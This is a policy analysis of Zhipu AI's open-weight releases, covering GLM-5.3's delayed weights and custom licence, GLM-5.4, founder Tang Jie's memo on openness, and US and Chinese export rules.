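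OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. That control lasts as long as the companies keep their weights private, while Zhipu's lasted two weeks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with such skills would speed up attacks. He runs a competitor, so there is reason to be cautious about his motives, but his argument doesn't depend on them. Zhipu's delay gave defenders a short head start in finding and repairing flaws, but it did little to limit what anyone could do with GLM-5.3 from September on.

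### The GLM-5.3 License

Zhipu released the weights under a new licence. SiliconANGLE had reported on launch day that they would come under "an open-source license", and DeepLearning.AI's article noted that Zhipu had yet to announce one. The licence, written in English and Chinese, follows the MIT licence almost word for word. It covers the weights, configuration files and code, spells out the rights to run, deploy and fine-tune the model, and adds a condition.

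The condition applies to a company if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any consecutive 12 months. Such a company must pass a Zhipu security review before it uses GLM-5.3, or anything derived from it, "for any commercial purpose". The scope and method of the review are to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI".

As noze paraphrases the definition, model as a service means giving third parties access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The licence excludes from this definition end-user products that build the model into particular features, and companies that pass requests on to models hosted by someone else.

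The effect varies considerably by user. A small host with $50 million in yearly revenue that charges by the token for access to GLM-5.3 is selling a model as a service, but it is far below the revenue threshold, so it needs no review and owes Zhipu no fee, just as under MIT.

A hyperscale cloud company, one of the few that run data centres around the world, meets both tests. All its revenue counts, including what it earns from shops or advertising. Read literally, the clause requires such a company to pass Zhipu's review before it hosts GLM-5.3 or lets its own programmers use the model on commercial work. If Zhipu asked an American cloud company for unpublished technical details of its systems, the company could need an export licence to send them, because Zhipu is on the Entity List.

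A carmaker with $40 billion in revenue can run GLM-5.3 on its own servers for its staff without a review, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else. It can also build GLM-5.3 into a customer-service assistant. It would need a review if it had a subsidiary that sold access to models, because an affiliate's business and revenue both count.

Whether a company needs a review can therefore depend on the meaning of "affiliates", which the English text leaves undefined, as Brand and Lambert complain. For example, if a large cloud company owned a fifth of the small host, the host would need a review if a minority stake were enough to make them affiliates, but not if affiliation required control. The Chinese text uses 关联方, a term defined in Chinese law, so a Chinese and an American lawyer could reach different answers from the same document. Brand and Lambert consider the threshold very high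 for such a licence but think the uncertainty will discourage some companies from adopting the model.

GLM-5.3 is not open source under the Open Source Definition, the ten criteria that the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, uses to judge licences. The definition forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and it requires that the rights apply to everyone who receives the program, without a further licence. The GLM-5.3 License requires large companies in one line of business to ask permission, so it does not meet the definition, even though few companies are large enough to be affected.

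GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with about 320 billion parameters, has no such condition. Zhipu first offered it anonymously as "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and published the weights under the unmodified MIT licence in the same week as GLM-5.3. Some summaries wrongly list it under the custom licence. noze found that people had downloaded it 441,348 times by 2 September, compared with 94,403 times for GLM-5.3. The difference is probably due more to size than to licence, because few people have the hardware to run GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters.

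### Security measure or commercial lever

Zhipu calls the condition a security review, and there are reasons to believe this. The company attached it to the model whose hacking ability had worried it, and not to the smaller one. Zhipu cannot vet everyone who downloads the model, but it can review the few cloud providers through which many large businesses would use it, and perhaps require them to monitor that use.

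Revenue is an odd way to measure danger, however. An attacker can download GLM-5.3 or rent it from a small host that Zhipu has never reviewed, and a large cloud provider probably has better abuse controls than either option offers.

The threshold is easier to explain by money. *智谱分析师交流会* (李, 2026), a report on Zhipu's 16 September meeting with analysts, states that after the release of GLM-5.2 the company had enough computing power to serve only about 10% of the demand for its model. Other hosts served most of the rest, and the MIT licence did not require them to pay Zhipu. By the time of the meeting, less than three weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Zhipu had signed agreements with several leading Chinese and foreign clouds to share revenue from its models. According to the same report, Zhipu requires both "commercial authorisation" and a security review from clouds above $10 billion,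 although the licence clause mentions only the review.

Amazon Web Services, whose parent is far above the threshold, added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service in October and agreed to share revenue based on use (吕, 2026, *智谱股价涨超5%，AWS Bedrock接入GLM-5.3并按调用量分成*). Zhipu has a similar arrangement with Alibaba's cloud. These deals don't prove that the review is a pretence, since a company could want both safer hosting and a share of the income. But the clause gives Zhipu bargaining power that the MIT licence did not, and Zhipu soon earned income from it.

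Other Chinese developers also added licence conditions in 2026, and theirs are stricter than Zhipu's. Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence requires a commercial agreement from companies that sell inference or fine-tuning. MiniMax M3's licence requires one from companies above a revenue threshold and prohibits some uses. Google and Meta, by contrast, adopted the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### GLM-5.4

Zhipu also released its next flagship model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers first, but this time it set no date for releasing the weights. All Coding Plan subscribers got access on 23 November 2026. The API was to open after a safety assessment, and Zhipu planned to release the weights "in a responsible manner", according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that the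 company had not published a full technical description or benchmark results at launch.

The model was also available from the first day in several coding tools, including Zhipu's own ZCode. Zhipu had published ZCode's source code after a dispute over data.

The API opened on 2 December, nine days after the launch, at the same price as before, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). GLM-5.3's API had opened five days after its launch. By 5 December, Zhipu had neither published GLM-5.4's weights nor named a licence for them. Only 12 days had passed since the launch, and GLM-5.3's weights had taken 14, so it would be premature to call the new weights late. However, "in a responsible manner" is a much weaker commitment than "in two weeks", and it leaves room for another custom licence. Zhipu had also said that a significantly larger model would follow soon, but it had not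 yet appeared.

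## What Zhipu has said about openness

Zhipu has often praised openness, but each of its known promises to release weights covers a single model, except one that covered a year's releases. The table sorts its main statements into principles, announcements about one model, and promises to release weights in the future.

| Date | What Zhipu said | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | It had opened GLM-130B in 2022 and would stay in global AI | principle | MIT licence from April 2025 |
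| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 began a "Year of Open Source", with more models to come | promise | every numbered flagship under MIT for a year |
| June 2026 | Anyone could have GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence | announcement | weights within days |
| 11 July 2026 | Frontier AI should stay open to all | principle | a delay and a new licence in August |
| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3's weights would follow in two weeks | promise | kept |
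| 23 November 2026 | It would release GLM-5.4's weights "in a responsible manner" | promise without a date | no weights by 5 December |

Zhipu issued the January 2025 statement the night before its Entity List entry took effect. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces it in Chinese and English. Most of it is a rebuttal and a list of products. The company said it had open-sourced GLM-130B, although that model's licence allowed only non-commercial research. In the same passage it named GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, whose weights it never published. It promised to "continue to participate in the global AI arena" on principles of fairness, transparency and sustainability. A company that only sold access to closed models could keep that promise, so the statement does not commit Zhipu to releasing weights in the future.

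Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu Debuts GLM-4.5, Outperforming Rivals With Leaner and Faster AI Model*, attributes the phrase "Year of Open Source" to the company and not to any named executive. In Zhang's account, the year starts with GLM-4.5 in July, followed by base, reasoning, multimodal and agent models. Zhipu had already published the GLM-4-0414 series under the MIT license in April, before that start. Whether the phrase meant calendar 2025 or the twelve months after the launch, Zhipu kept its word on its flagship models, though it did not say what would happen afterwards.

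None of Zhipu's statements in the table contains a standing commitment to open weights. Poolside, an American company, made one in 2026, when it announced that "open weights are now our default" (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#22)*).

### Tang Jie's memo

Zhipu's fullest defence of openness is a memo that its founder, the Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie, sent to staff on 11 July 2026. Bloomberg reported it the next day, and *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) summarised the report in English. The full text, Tang's *巨浪已来* (2026) ("The great wave has arrived"), is mostly about a two-year plan to put research ahead of quick revenue, with one section on openness.

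Tang writes there that real safety comes from many people building, sharing and supervising AI in the open, not from technical barriers, and that frontier AI should not belong to a few people or be subject to a few rules that can take it away at any time. Zhipu had used almost the same words when it launched GLM-5.2 in June. The wording was topical because Anthropic had shelved its Claude Fable 5 model the day before to comply with a US directive blocking foreign users, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*.

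The claim about safety resembles the usual argument for open-source software, in which many people read the code, someone finds a flaw, and users install the fix. Open weights let researchers test GLM-5.2 on their own machines, study its internals and publish what they find without asking Zhipu. Fixing what they find is harder. If a model is good at breaking into computers, a safer version helps only if people switch to it, and a criminal with the old copy has no reason to.

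The main objection to Tang's argument is that Zhipu cannot recall weights or see what people do with them. Outsiders can supervise a published model in the sense of examining it, but nobody can supervise its use on private machines. Tang's critics fear open weights for the same reason he values them, which is that no government or company can take them back.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected American organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Shen (2026) recounts in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*. Anthropic later compared the preview version of Mythos with GLM-5.3, as EconoTimes reports in *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed an attack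 from start to finish in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and attacks in a sealed test environment differ from attacks on a real hospital. But there is only a small gap between a model that Anthropic thought too risky for general release and one that nobody can withdraw. The US government's testers, using a wider set of benchmarks, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, so only defenders with access to the best American models had a head start. Tang has a point about defenders without that access, since a small company abroad can use GLM-5.3 to search its own software for security flaws.

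Tang doesn't say what should happen when openness and safety conflict. Elsewhere in the memo, he calls safety the precondition for society to allow a powerful technology. He plans to spend on the order of 10 billion (presumably yuan) on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. He also wants models to master long tasks, such as tirelessly hunting for bugs.

A month later, his company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation because of that same skill. Tang had also praised the MIT licence for letting anyone download, deploy and sell GLM-5.2, regardless of the kind of organisation, but the GLM-5.3 License does distinguish between organisations. Li Zixuan, who runs the company's Z.ai business, played this down when the weights came out. According to IT之家's August report, he said companies above the revenue threshold need a review only if they offer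 the model to others as a service. The licence's wording is broader and covers any commercial use by a large host, so a company relying on Li's reading would be safer getting it in writing.

American companies have also struggled to reconcile the two aims. In late July, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others published an open letter on open source, and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether they meant it. Three weeks later, OpenAI's president warned about GLM-5.3.

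Two years earlier, in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu had accepted an outside standard for such decisions by joining 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Geopolitechs notes that it was the first Chinese company to do so publicly. Under these voluntary commitments, signatories agreed to assess a model's severe risks before releasing it, to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework covering these steps by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu published none by then, and neither Tang's memo nor the company's explanation of the August delay mentions one. The extra fortnight of testing fits the spirit of the commitments, but Zhipu announced the release date before it had finished the tests and named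 no result that would have made it keep the weights private.

### Motives for open release

Besides its principles, Zhipu had commercial reasons to publish its models. One was to reach foreign developers, including those who would not send their code to a Chinese company's servers, since open weights can be run elsewhere. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, Florian Brand, who tracks open models, described using GLM-5.2 through a copy that his employer runs, though he did so for speed and not out of distrust. Price also matters. Chang places the release of GLM-5.2 in a trend of Chinese companies courting users whom rising American prices had driven away. Zhipu's subscription cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans.

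Those subscriptions are a second motive, since programmers who try a free model may then pay Zhipu to run it for them. In an introduction to Tang's memo, the Chinese news site 36氪 put the annual recurring revenue of Zhipu's model platform at 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026, up sixtyfold in a year. Open releases may have helped bring in customers, but GLM also became much better at programming over the same period, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

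This motive for openness is limited because other hosts can sell the same model. Brand and Lambert call Zhipu a "pure" model maker, meaning a company whose stated aim is to train models at or near the frontier. Alibaba can use its open models to sell closed ones, and Nvidia sells more chips when open models do well. Zhipu has no comparable second business, so it has more reason than Alibaba to want a share of what other hosts earn. It began collecting a share after GLM-5.3.

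Recruitment is plausibly another motive, since researchers often like people outside the company to be able to see and use their work, but Tang doesn't mention it in the memo.

DeepSeek's example probably mattered more, since Zhipu adopted the MIT licence three months after DeepSeek used it for R1. Tang has acknowledged that DeepSeek influenced his research plans, saying that R1 had more or less ended the exploration of chatbots, after which Zhipu bet on coding and reasoning. He was not talking about licences, so only the timing suggests that DeepSeek influenced the choice of licence.

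State policy may also have influenced Zhipu's openness. Its investors include funds owned by Chinese cities, and Tang writes that AI must serve "national strategy" as well as human welfare. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* reports that Beijing presents open Chinese models as a development tool for poorer countries. This would give a company with state investors a reason to release its models openly, but it is not evidence that anyone told Zhipu to.

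### Whether the Entity List pushed Zhipu towards openness

There is no direct evidence linking Zhipu's open release of its best model in July 2025 to its addition to the US Entity List that January. Zhipu announced no change in its release policy when it responded to the listing, and Tang's memo never mentions the Entity List.

The inference usually starts from China's limited access to chips. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Chinese companies facing US curbs on high-end chips gave priority to open models built on "good enough" technology. This is plausible because a developer without enough chips to serve its users can publish the weights and let others supply the machines, and Zhipu was short of computing power in 2026. A US congressional advisory body also sees open source as a "self-reinforcing" advantage that helps China compete despite the chip limits, according to China Economic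 Review's *US advisory says China's open-source AI threatens US lead*.

But this argument concerns the general chip controls, not the listing. In 2025 Zhipu behaved much like companies that were not listed, so its behaviour doesn't show that the listing mattered. DeepSeek adopted the MIT licence in the month of the listing, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence that April. Zhipu had also been publishing weights since 2022, though on stricter terms.

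The explanation became even weaker in 2026, when Zhipu began to delay releasing its weights and added a condition to its licence while the listing stayed in force. A constant restriction cannot by itself explain a move towards openness and then a partial move back. The listing may have had a smaller effect, for example by making free downloads more attractive to foreign companies nervous about signing a contract with a listed firm, but nobody has produced evidence of that either.

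### Pressure from Beijing

Tang sent his memo four days after Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies at the talks. In *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, Nusca (2026) writes that the commerce ministry led the meetings and that participants discussed both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Tang's complaint about rules that can take AI away fits the American restrictions of June most naturally, but it applies equally to the limits his own government was discussing.

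Chinese officials had reasons both to allow and to restrict open releases. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, warned that cutting off all new releases could wreck China's competitiveness abroad. It also pointed out that American attackers without access to the best American models could use a powerful open Chinese model against China. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy whom Shen interviewed, thought Beijing might decide, as Washington had, that such models were too dangerous to release.

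Later in July Xi Jinping publicly backed openness. He attended Shanghai's annual AI conference in person for the first time since 2018 and presented a new international AI organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). Nathan Lambert said in the podcast with Brand that Xi had committed directly to open source as a strategy, but without a detailed plan. Brand wondered whether MiniMax would now return to fully open licences. Zhipu moved away from them within six weeks, when it published GLM-5.3 under its new licence.

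The detail came on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Unlike the US listing, which restricts what Zhipu can obtain, these rules would restrict what it can export. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) gives three tests for large models: at least 2 trillion parameters, training that took 10²⁶ calculations, or a place in the global top ten on certain assessments, which the draft doesn't name.

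GLM-4.5 would have been far below the size and computing thresholds. A common estimate of training computation is six times the active parameters times the tokens, which gives

6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ calculations,

or about a twentieth of the limit, leaving out reinforcement learning. The next flagship is another matter. Zhipu's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, as 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*.

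Even so, the draft is much milder towards open models than the July reports suggested. It would exempt technology that is already public, including every GLM model whose weights have been released. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that new open releases would get simplified licensing. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster described the licensing as automatic, with export allowed as soon as the company reports it. Selling foreigners access through an API or an app would not count as an export.

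Two provisions could still apply to Zhipu. The ministries want to restrict exports of AI for discovering software vulnerabilities. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to do this, but it is unclear whether a general model with that skill would be covered. The ministries also propose to ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and to restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data". Zhipu doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether either data rule would apply.

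The ministries had not issued a final list when EconoTimes reported on the draft in late October, and public comments closed on 15 November. A separate registration rule has applied to some transfers, including licences for overseas use, since 16 October. The state-media account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly. It didn't mention Zhipu, which may have registered without publicity or may not yet have needed to. GLM-5.4 is the first Zhipu flagship since the rule took effect, and Zhipu has not said whether registration affects when it will publish the weights.
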